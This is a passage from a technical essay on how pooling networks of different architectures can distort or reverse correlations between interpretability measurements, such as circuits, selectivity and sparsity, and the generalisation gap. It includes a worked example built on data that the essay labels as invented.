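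| Output dimension, partial | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| Compression, partial | −0.71 | −0.82 to −0.54 | −0.91 to −0.23 |
| Depth | 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.78 | 0.13 to 0.88 |

With 13 observations, the interval for the unadjusted correlation of output dimension includes zero. The intervals for the partial correlations still exclude zero, but they range from weak to very strong correlations. Networks in the same family differ, so the appropriate interval may lie between those in the two columns. But the 13 families are not independent. Wide ResNet and ResNeXt are variations on ResNet, and EfficientNetV2 is a revision of EfficientNet, so one could reasonably count ten families.

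The nine MobileNet, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet networks also have a disproportionate influence, accounting for roughly 60% of the variance in accuracy, again assuming even spacing within families. All nine are small networks designed to use little compute, and they include most of the least accurate networks in the survey. Repeating the analysis without these three families would show whether output dimension still predicts accuracy among larger networks.

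## Circuit and neuron measurements as predictors

Effective dimension describes all the units of a layer together. Interpretability researchers often study single units, or the connections behind one behaviour, and then average their measurements into a number for the whole network. This number reflects how the network reaches its answers more directly than a weight norm does, so it might track generalisation more reliably. But it still depends on the architecture, so pooling networks with different architectures can also reverse its correlation with the generalisation gap.

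### Class selectivity

A unit is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class than to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measure this as

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of these two averages)

A unit whose average activation is 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1, and one that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

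Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost without it. Robustness to losing units was more informative about generalisation. As units were switched off, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among networks of one architecture trained on correct labels, those that generalised better lost accuracy more slowly.

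Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity directly by adding a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded it. Penalising it raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and removing nearly all of it reduced accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and dataset they tried. Both very low and very high selectivity can therefore hurt accuracy, so the sign of the correlation between the two could depend on which part of the selectivity range a collection of networks covers.

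*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) uses an automated score to estimate how easily a person could learn from example images what activates a unit. Across more than 70 million units in 835 public vision models, more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. A layer's width and position also affected the score, so differences in architecture may explain part of this trend. The same trend appeared during training, where the architecture is fixed, but accuracy and interpretability can both change with training time without affecting each other.

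### Seventy-five circuits from five models

Circuits provide a clearer example of misleading pooling. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, all from the Pythia family and trained on the same public text. The task is to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after reading "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", the model should predict "D".

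An automated procedure finds a circuit by testing the model's connections one at a time. It replaces each connection's signal with the signal from a corrupted input, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. The researchers ran this procedure three times for each of five word sets, four drawn from different frequency bands and one mixed, which produced 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

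They then computed structural measurements (such as the share of connections kept), functional ones (such as the circuit's accuracy by itself) and representational ones (such as the layer where word frequency is easiest to read from the activations). For each pair of measurements, they compared the pooled Spearman correlation with the average correlation within models. They excluded the mixed word set from this analysis, which left 60 circuits.

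| Measurements compared | Pairs | Counted as Simpson's paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and function | 80 | 47 |
| Structure and representation | 80 | 66 |
| Representation and function | 64 | 40 |

The main text's 153 cases are correlations that "reverse or disappear" within models, so not all of them are Simpson-style reversals, although one caption defines the paradox as a change of sign. For example, the share of a circuit's connections that occur for every word set has a correlation of −0.961 with the best layer for reading word frequency. The average within models is −0.122, which has the same sign but is close to zero. The paper lists both values for six of the counted cases. Four keep their sign, one moves to +0.003, and only one clearly reverses, from −0.937 to +0.184.

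The variance shares explain why the pooled values are so uninformative. Model identity accounts for at least 75% of the variance in 25 of the 26 measurements, including 99.6% for the share of connections kept and 93.0% for circuit accuracy. With those two shares, the identity for pooled correlations gives the within-model correlation a weight of

√(0.004 × 0.070) ≈ 0.017

Even a perfect correlation within models would barely change the pooled correlation, which therefore describes little more than the order of five models. (The reported correlations use ranks, whose variance shares may differ slightly.) Two unrelated measurements of five models would have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 in magnitude one time in twelve. This happens when they put the models in the same or opposite order, or within one swap of neighbours of either. The published p-values, some below 0.0001, treat the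 75 circuits as independent.

Measuring circuit size in a different way can also reverse the pooled correlation.

| Model | Connections in the model | Share kept | Connections kept | Circuit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 | 41.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 | 92.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 | 93.1% |
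| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 | 87.9% |

Across all 75 circuits, accuracy correlates at −0.46 with the share of the model's connections that a circuit contains and at +0.59 with the number of connections. The five rows of averages alone give −0.4 and +0.6. Within a model, the share is always the number divided by the same total, so both rank circuits identically. Like the choice between averaging and summing norms over layers, the choice between share and number affects only comparisons between architectures, where it changes the sign of the correlation.

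Some of the pairs provide little information about function, because the paper counts a circuit's relative size as a functional measurement. It does so because a small circuit that still works is considered better. The strongest correlation between structure and function, 1.00 both pooled and within models, therefore compares the share of connections kept with itself. The pair chosen to illustrate the paradox, with correlations of 0.96 pooled and 0.01 within models, also uses relative size as its functional measurement. None of the functional measurements is a generalisation gap, so the study shows how pooling can distort circuit correlations but does not test whether circuits predict generalisation.

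### How much a circuit depends on the method

Uncertainty about which connections belong to a circuit also affects any predictor based on circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three extractions for the same frequency band, but the circuits worked equally well on each other's test data. Connections found for only one band also helped on the other bands, 81% to 97% as much as on the band where they were found. Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that they compute something different. The number of connections varied much less between extractions than which connections were found, so this noise affects circuit size less.

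The extraction method matters too. Circuits of the same size selected with another common method shared only 28% to 60% of their connections with the originals. In the four larger models, these new circuits recovered at most 15% of the full model's accuracy.

Even a fixed circuit can be tested in two ways. The stricter test keeps only the selected connections, while the looser test keeps every outgoing connection of each component that has at least one selected connection. For the connections common to all five word sets, accuracy falls from 0.30 in Pythia-70m to 0.12 in Pythia-1.4b under the stricter test, but rises from about 0.51 to about 0.97 under the looser test. The choice of test therefore determines whether these shared connections appear to work better in the larger or the smaller model.

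### Stability across versions of a task

If circuits can differ without computing different things, it is less clear what an unstable circuit means. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes that a model generalises better when it uses a consistent circuit across versions of a task. Instead of deciding which connections belong to the circuit, Sun gives every connection an importance score:

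importance = average rise in error when the connection is disabled

Stability is the average Spearman correlation between the importance scores for different versions of the task. Calculating it doesn't require choosing which connections to keep, so a small change in importance cannot push a connection across a threshold, whereas it can in the Pythia circuits.

Sun examined Gemma-2-2b, a language model with two billion weights, on addition problems divided into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Sun then linked types whose importance scores correlated at 0.6 or higher, which produced roughly five clusters. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different cluster from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the two lengths could change accuracy by more than 20%.

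In another model, phi-1.5, adding redundant parentheses to logical expressions built only from "not", "True" and "False" changed the circuit and lowered performance by 40%. But in expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should treat expressions with and without them differently. Researchers therefore need to know which versions of a task should share a procedure before they can treat a stable circuit as a sign of good generalisation.

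Each of these comparisons is within a single model, so they suggest where that model will fail but do not test whether the more stable of two models generalises better, whether or not the two share an architecture. Sun also found that asking Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b to reason step by step made their circuits more stable and their answers to questions about sports more accurate, but the prompt could have caused the two changes separately.

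### Attention patterns that forecast a rule

A direct test needs many networks that perform alike on familiar data but differently on new data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created such a collection in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network can solve the task with a counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or with a nesting rule, which also requires every parenthesis to open before it closes. The string `)(` passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule because it closes a parenthesis before opening one.

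Every training string satisfies both the nesting rule and the equal-count rule, or neither, so a network can reach perfect accuracy with either rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind, which leaves almost no generalisation gap to predict. The prediction target is instead which rule a network applies to strings that have equal counts but are wrongly nested.

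The networks have one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. An attention head controls how much the network draws on each earlier symbol. Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues examined the attention from the end of each string. They searched for heads that separate the symbols into two sets, those where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point and all the rest. In `())(`, only the third symbol belongs to the first set. A head qualifies if it separates the two sets perfectly in at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

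Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. Only 68% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had such a head, so its absence is less informative than its presence.

Li and colleagues also compared predictors on networks held out from fitting. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

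| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Held-out settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For random held-out networks, depth, width and weight decay were better predictors than the internal measurements. The right-hand column shows results for groups of 30 networks that share a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the fitting data. For these groups, the settings were almost useless as predictors, while the head and the attention statistics kept much of their predictive value.

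Pooling across depths probably inflates the head's score of 0.85. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule and never had a qualifying head, so the random test includes many easy cases. The test with held-out settings excludes them, because a group without any nesting networks cannot be scored. The score on that test, 0.73, is therefore a better estimate of how much the head improves prediction once depth is known. Within the combinations of depth and weight decay that produced both kinds of behaviour, networks with a qualifying head followed the nesting rule more closely. The direction of the relationship was therefore the same across architectures and with depth fixed.

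The effects of the training settings varied across architectures. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards the nesting rule, but one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting.

Li and colleagues then disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On new strings, networks with heads that picked out the wrongly closed symbols followed the nesting rule less closely afterwards, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply it. Networks with heads that picked out the remaining symbols followed the rule more closely. Both kinds of head predicted use of the nesting rule about equally well, even though the second kind hindered its use.

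Chou and colleagues argue that reverse-engineering circuits often fails to provide the high-level signals needed to anticipate failures, and they look for markers instead. The use of heads in this study combines the two approaches. Li and colleagues found the heads by reasoning about how a network might check nesting, but the heads can be useful predictors even if that reasoning is wrong about the mechanism.

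A companion experiment used 79 larger Transformers that turn English statements into questions. They share one architecture and differ essentially only in their random seeds. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that uses the sentence's structure should move "does" to the front, while a network that moves the first auxiliary verb will produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules fit the training sentences.

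Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that focus on the main clause's auxiliary verb. Judging from the published figures, about 45 of the 59 networks with such a head mostly used the structural rule (76%), compared with about 8 of the 20 without one (40%). Disabling these heads changed almost nothing. The networks all share the same architecture and training settings, so this modest trend cannot come from pooling different ones. Both experiments use artificial tasks with known competing rules, which makes it much easier to guess what internal pattern to look for.

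### Matching circuits across kinds of image

Banerjee and colleagues tested circuit alignment on more ordinary image classifiers. Their 48 networks combine four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. Most of the analysis uses PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each network trains on three styles, and the aim is to predict its accuracy on the fourth. The method needs images in the training styles to extract the circuits, but none in the new style.

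Banerjee and colleagues report a pooled rank correlation of 0.88. Within groups of 12 networks, the correlation is 0.91 to 0.95 when the networks share an architecture and 0.89 to 0.96 when they share a training objective. Neither grouping shows any sign of a reversal.

A common cause could still explain this. Networks trained in the ordinary way had low alignment and low accuracy, while those trained to find features that work in every style had high values of both. If architecture and objective each raise or lower alignment and accuracy together, alignment would predict accuracy within every architecture, because the objectives differ, and within every objective, because the architectures differ. It could do so even if alignment and accuracy were unrelated among networks with the same architecture and objective. Only three networks share both an architecture and an objective, which is too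 few to check.

In the same comparison, the rank correlations of older summaries with accuracy on PACS were 0.37 for the path norm, 0.14 for sharpness and −0.19 for spectral complexity. Accuracy on held-out images in the training styles had a correlation of 0.73, so the baseline for circuit alignment was a fairly good predictor that requires no interpretability. Mixing architectures may have lowered the older summaries' correlations, and computing them within each architecture would show by how much.

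Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking by alignment settles down as one samples more styles. If two networks differ in alignment by m on average and this difference has a standard deviation of σ across M independently sampled styles, then

probability of the wrong order ≤ σ² / (M × m²)

With m = σ = 0.1 and three styles, the limit is 1/3, which is not very reassuring. More importantly, the theorem is about how networks rank by alignment. To conclude that they rank the same way by accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that the more accurate of two networks always has the higher average alignment. The experiments support a strong trend, but a correlation of 0.88 means that the assumption fails for some pairs.

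The paper's breakdown by architecture mentions a VGG19 network, which is not among the four architectures listed for the collection. The main text describes measuring the accuracies by training and testing the networks, but a footnote attributes them to a public repository. The within-architecture results would be more convincing if the paper clearly identified the networks and the source of their accuracies.

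### One architecture with six starting points

Keeping the architecture fixed is not always enough, because networks can also start from different pretrained weights. Peng and colleagues started vision transformers from random weights or one of five sets of pretrained weights. For each starting point, they varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and trained either the last layer or the whole network. To choose a network before deployment, they use dependency depth bias, a measure of how a circuit's dependencies are spread over the layers.

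On PACS, they trained on each style in turn and tested on each of the others, which gives 12 tasks. One version of their circuit measure had Spearman correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 with accuracy in the new style, averaging 0.90. Ordinary accuracy in the training style had an average correlation of 0.88, so it ranked these networks almost as well. The circuit measure did better in 10 of the 12 tasks, but usually by very little. Its advantage was larger in linear fit, with an average R² of 0.86 compared with 0.77.

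The starting points account for much of the variation. Networks that began from random weights averaged 20% accuracy in new styles, and those pretrained to fill in missing parts of images averaged 24%. The other four starting points averaged between 66% and 70%. If these weak and strong groups did not overlap in accuracy, a summary that separated them but was otherwise random would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.67. The published correlations for each task combine all six starting points, so they are evidence that the summaries predict accuracy within one architecture, but not among networks with the same pretraining.

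Changing the type of new image can also reverse a correlation in this collection. RankMe, a measure related to effective dimension, correlated positively with accuracy when the new images were photographs, paintings or cartoons (0.44 to 0.82). The correlation was negative in all three tasks with sketches (−0.27 to −0.45).

Banerjee and colleagues compared dependency depth bias with circuit alignment on the vision transformers in their own collection. The rank correlation with accuracy on PACS was 0.89 for dependency depth bias and 0.91 for circuit alignment. This difference is negligible given how few vision transformers the collection contains.

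Peng and colleagues propose the circuit shift score for monitoring a network after deployment. They extract the trained network's circuit on familiar images and again on new images, then measure the distance between the two. One version compares the importance scores of all connections by rank, much as Sun does for language models. A large distance should indicate that accuracy has fallen. They report that the score improves the correlation with performance by an average of 34.1% over existing measures.

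These correlations compare sets of images using only one network per collection, so they do not show whether the score can compare networks. The image sets also fall into groups. Peng and colleagues made the nine new sets for PACS by randomly dividing the photographs, paintings and cartoons into three parts each, so the nine points contain little more information about changes of style than three would.

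In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, each of the 34 new sets is one slide from one of five hospitals. If the circuit shift score and the network's accuracy both differ between hospitals, they could correlate strongly across all the slides even if the score did not predict accuracy among slides from the same hospital. Computing the correlation separately for each of the three hospitals with ten slides would test this.

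## What an interpretability claim can rest on a correlation across networks

Suppose a researcher measures an internal property of many trained networks, plots it against the generalisation gap and finds a clear trend. The researcher might then make any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Relevant correlation | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The summary forecasts the gap of new networks from the same population | Pooled, or within-group if the new networks share a known architecture | Networks kept out of the fit, and a comparison with simple predictors |
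| The summary ranks architectures | Between-group | Many unrelated architectures, some of them kept out of the fit |
| The property makes networks generalise | Within-group, with training settings also accounted for | Experiments that change the property |

The meaning of "the same population" is often unclear because researchers rarely say which other networks a finding should hold for, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Trott defines a network by its architecture, starting weights and training data. He looked for attention heads that focus on the previous word in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained with nine random seeds. The heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in every model, but their layer varied even between models of the same size. Findings about when a mechanism forms may therefore carry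 over to new networks even if findings about its location do not.

Larger models also formed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. That comparison uses 36 networks but only four model sizes, and extra seeds do not increase the number of sizes compared.

### A worked example: sparser features

One example is the claim that networks with sparser features generalise better. In the invented data below, sparsity is the percentage of units that are inactive on a typical image, and the generalisation gap is in percentage points. Networks with the same architecture differ only in their training settings.

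| Architecture | Layers | Networks (sparsity, gap) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | (27, 12), (29, 10), (31, 11), (33, 9) | (30, 10.5) |
| B | 8 | (30, 14), (32, 12), (34, 13), (36, 11) | (33, 12.5) |
| C | 10 | (33, 13), (35, 11), (37, 12), (39, 10) | (36, 11.5) |
| D | 22 | (51, 2.5), (55, 6.5), (59, 4.5), (63, 8.5) | (57, 5.5) |

The pooled correlation is −0.76. If the 16 networks were independent, chance would produce a correlation this strong less than one time in a thousand.

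The simplest test is to report the pooled, between-group and within-group correlations, along with the share of each variable's variance that lies between groups (η²). Here the between-group correlation is −0.92, the within-group correlation is +0.11, and η² is 0.93 for sparsity and 0.77 for the gap. The within-group term contributes only about 0.01 in the identity for pooled correlations, so the pooled value reflects the differences between four architectures.

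Sparsity is strongly correlated with the generalisation gap in every architecture in the table, at −0.8 in A, B and C and +0.8 in D. The within-group correlation is only +0.11 because these opposite correlations mostly cancel, so it doesn't show that sparsity hardly matters once the architecture is fixed. D's networks count for more because they are twice as spread out on both quantities. Halving D's spread would change the within-group correlation to −0.40 without changing the correlation in any architecture.

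Fitting a separate line to each architecture avoids this problem:

gap = intercept of the architecture + slope of the architecture × sparsity

The slope is −0.4 for architectures A, B and C, and +0.4 for D. If only the intercepts may differ, the shared slope is 0.06, which describes none of the architectures. Teng and Lin note that trends can conflict because a common cause is imbalanced, because effects differ between subgroups, or both. The table could contain both, since D is much deeper than the others and has the opposite slope.

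Slopes fitted separately for each architecture are noisy when there are only a few networks per architecture. A mixed-effects model reduces the noise by treating the slopes as draws from a common distribution and estimating its mean and spread, but four architectures are too few to estimate the spread well. Fitting separate slopes also can't determine whether sparsity or a training setting such as weight decay causes the trend within an architecture.

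### Predicting architectures left out of the fit

We can test whether a summary works for new architectures by fitting a line to all but one architecture and using it to predict the gaps of the networks in the one left out. A line fitted to A, B and C predicts an average gap of 9.3 points for D, but the true average is 5.5. It also puts five of the six pairs of D networks in the wrong order. Leaving out each of the four architectures in turn, the predicted averages are off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 3.0 for guessing the average gap of the other three architectures.

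Depth predicts an architecture's average gap better than sparsity does. In this table, the average gap is exactly 16.5 minus half the number of layers, so a line fitted to depth in any three architectures predicts the fourth perfectly. Once depth is known, sparsity therefore doesn't help rank these architectures.

Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, ran a similar test on real networks. The training images contained a coloured pixel that revealed the label. A predictor used quantities such as the gradient norm and the network's confidence to predict whether accuracy on images without the pixel would soon fall behind. It was right 74% of the time on new runs of the convolutional network used to fit it, but only 58% on a fully connected network, where guessing would score 50%. A version that used only the confidence and entropy of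 the outputs kept a substantial part of its predictive value. This fits the pattern in Cheng and colleagues' mixed collections, where the function norm's correlation held after pooling but the parameter norm's did not.

Leaving out one architecture is too easy a test if a similar one stays in the fitting data, as when one predicts Wide ResNets from ResNets, so it is safer to leave out the whole family. For a similar reason, Monin put each training run entirely in either the fitting data or the test data, because neighbouring windows of a run share 99 of their 100 steps.

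### Resampling whole families

Uncertainty estimates should also keep each family's networks together. In the sparsity example, this means drawing four architectures at random with replacement, keeping all the networks of each, recomputing the pooled correlation, and repeating. The middle 95% of the results run from −0.84 to −0.11, whereas the usual formula, which treats the 16 networks as independent, gives −0.91 to −0.43. About a third of the draws omit architecture D, and the pooled correlation for A, B and C alone is only −0.22.

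Four architectures are too few for a reliable interval, and resampling also assumes that families are independent. Keeping each family together when resampling still makes sense, because language models of one family can resemble each other, as image classifiers do. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar and translation benchmark for language models, used models from five families to help select its questions. Meta's models scored 0.12 higher on questions chosen without the answers of the Meta model used in selection, probably because they tend to get the same questions wrong as that model. OpenAI's models showed no comparable effect, so the amount of independent information in a family can vary.

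Dropping one family at a time is a simpler check. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), which forecasts when certain words will start to attract a large share of a language model's attention, repeats its analysis without each model in turn. For one forecast, the confidence interval includes zero only when GLM-4 is left out. In a separate test on held-out prompt families, one set of measurements raised a forecast's average precision by a mean of 0.150, but the median gain was zero and average precision rose in only two of the five families.

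These tests support little of the original claim about sparsity. In architectures A, B and C, networks with features five points sparser had gaps about two points smaller, but in D the trend was reversed. If sparsity and the gap were unrelated, the sparser network would have the smaller gap in at least five of an architecture's six pairs one time in six. This would happen in all three architectures one time in 216, but that probability is too low if the researcher chose A, B and C after seeing the slopes.

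Choosing control variables after seeing the results causes the same problem. With one control V, the slope of the gap Y on the summary X has the sign of

r_XY − r_XV × r_VY

If a summary correlates at 0.4 with the gap, controlling for a variable that correlates at 0.7 with both makes the correlation negative, since the partial correlation has the same sign as 0.4 − 0.7² = −0.09. Hu and Yang (2026) prove in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* that a large pool of candidate variables is very likely to contain one that reverses the sign and makes the new result look statistically significant. Network researchers can choose controls from dozens of recorded training settings, so they should fix both the controls and the groups in advance, or confirm the result on new networks.

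### Comparison with simple predictors

Depth was a hard baseline to beat in the example. Other baselines are the number of weights, the training settings and the training loss. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) compares how well such baselines and internal measurements predict final accuracy after five passes through the training data. It uses 23,788 training runs across six combinations of architecture and dataset.

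The baseline used only the loss and training accuracy so far. Adding gradient noise and weight-norm growth raised R² by between 0.005 and 0.060. Every confidence interval excluded zero, but the smallest improvements would make no practical difference. The largest improvement was for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where these two measurements reduced the average error by 2.6 percentage points. Adding four training settings to the baseline instead reduced it by about 3.5 points.

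When networks change over time, the number of training steps is another baseline. In Trott's study, a single curve that depends only on the training step accounts for 95% of the variation in the strongest previous-word head across all the models. But in Monin's experiment, the training step alone could not predict when accuracy was about to fall behind, so the internal measurements provided information that training time did not.

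A network property may affect generalisation even if a simple predictor tracks the gap more closely. For example, deeper networks might generalise better because their features are sparser, in which case depth could predict the gap as well as sparsity does.

### Comparison with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

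They propose applying the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Probes are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. In one test, probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 20 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. With 20 copies, p can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, and a single copy that does as well as the original raises it to 0.095. A failure in such a small test is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing.

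The equivalent for a correlation across networks is to compute the summary for untrained copies of each architecture. Suppose the untrained copies of A, B, C and D already had sparsities of about 30, 33, 36 and 57. The differences in sparsity between architectures would then come from their design, not from anything the networks learned. Sparsity could still help predict the generalisation gap, but the between-group correlation would not be evidence about learned features.

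Shuffling the generalisation gaps tests whether an association could arise by chance. One should shuffle the gaps within each architecture to test a claim about networks within an architecture, and shuffle whole architectures to test a claim about architectures. Four architectures allow only 24 arrangements.

Passing such tests is a very weak requirement, as Méloux and colleagues say themselves. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the data equally well.

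### Noise from the measurement

The measurements can also be too noisy for the comparison. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers score these features automatically by asking one language model to describe what activates each feature and another to test the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They also compared three autoencoder designs.

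For all four scores they studied, these pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the autoencoder design. For one score on the model Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. They measure reliability as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features is how much a feature's score changes when one repeats the measurement. Across different random draws, the estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.35, and values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor.

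Averages over many features were steadier, which is reassuring for network-level summaries. But on Pythia-160M, the average of one score still ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus. If researchers scored two families of networks on different corpora, such a difference could create a false between-group correlation. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting the reliability. High reliability would show only that the score measures something consistently, which may not be interpretability.

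Random noise in a summary also weakens its correlation with the gap:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Noise in a summary affects comparisons within an architecture most. Suppose the summary's true variance is 9 between architectures and 1 within them, and noise adds 1. Its reliability is then 10/11, or 0.91, across all networks, but only 1/2 within an architecture, where a true correlation of −0.8 would appear as −0.57. A weak correlation within an architecture can therefore occur because the summary is too noisy to detect small differences, even if the relationship exists.

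### Training penalties and explanations

None of these tests can establish the third claim, that the property makes networks generalise. Establishing it requires changing the property, commonly by adding a penalty for it to the training loss. Cheng and colleagues caution that a penalty can improve networks in a particular setting even if the penalised quantity doesn't explain differences among trained networks. A quantity explains those differences if smaller values consistently go with better generalisation across a population of networks. For example, penalising the squared parameter norm often improves test performance, yet rescaling layers can change this norm greatly without affecting the function the network computes.

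A penalty can help even if the quantity it reduces does not matter in itself. In a network with normalisation layers, shrinking the weights leaves the outputs unchanged but makes each training step change the direction of the weights more. Weight decay can therefore act partly like a higher learning rate.

Cheng and colleagues expect that a quantity with strong explanatory power will usually make a promising penalty. That is reasonable if the quantity influences generalisation. But if depth caused both the sparsity and the small gaps in the invented table, and sparsity had no effect of its own, penalising dense features would not narrow the gaps. Leavitt and Morcos's experiments with class selectivity show that penalising a property that seems helpful can improve accuracy, so it is worth testing penalties directly.

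Zhang and colleagues found that effective degree, which measures how much a network's output fluctuates between inputs, correlates with the generalisation gap. They then penalised effective degree during training, and the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.8% to 90.8%. Two methods for finding flat solutions left accuracy almost unchanged.

This is good evidence that the penalty is useful, but weaker evidence that a lower effective degree caused the improvement. The penalised network also processes blends of training images, and the standard version of the penalty uses the true labels at either end of each blend. Without those labels, accuracy was still 90.0%, and mixup, which also trains on blends, reached only 88.8%, so neither the labels nor the blends seem sufficient to explain the improvement. One could test the role of effective degree further by lowering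 it in several unrelated ways and checking whether equal reductions bring similar improvements, a kind of check that Yadav's noise experiments failed.

Even an intervention that succeeds in one setting may not work in others. Zhang and colleagues report that their penalty can fail when the simplest features are easy to exploit but generalise poorly.

### When the pooled correlation is the right one

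Someone choosing among existing networks doesn't need a causal explanation. In the invented table, the sparsest of the 16 networks has a gap of 8.5 points, smaller than that of every network in A, B and C. The within-group correlation of +0.11 is much less useful for this choice, because following it would mean ignoring sparsity or even avoiding it. But picking the sparsest network also means picking the worst one in D, where the least sparse network has a gap of only 2.5 points.

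Trott notes that the available models reflect research and commercial interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. This is a serious problem for general claims about networks, but not for someone choosing from a fixed library, because the library is their whole population. It becomes a problem again when someone adds an architecture that doesn't follow the correlation found in the existing models.

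Comparing only networks with the same architecture can also remove the differences a researcher wants to study. In the example, 93% of the variance in sparsity lies between architectures. Suppose greater depth makes features sparser, and sparser features reduce the gap. Comparisons within architectures can still estimate the effect of sparsity, but only from the remaining 7% of the variance, where noise matters more. Some properties, such as having skip connections, may not vary within an architecture. To study these, researchers could train many architectures that differ in one design choice at a time, using the same training recipe.
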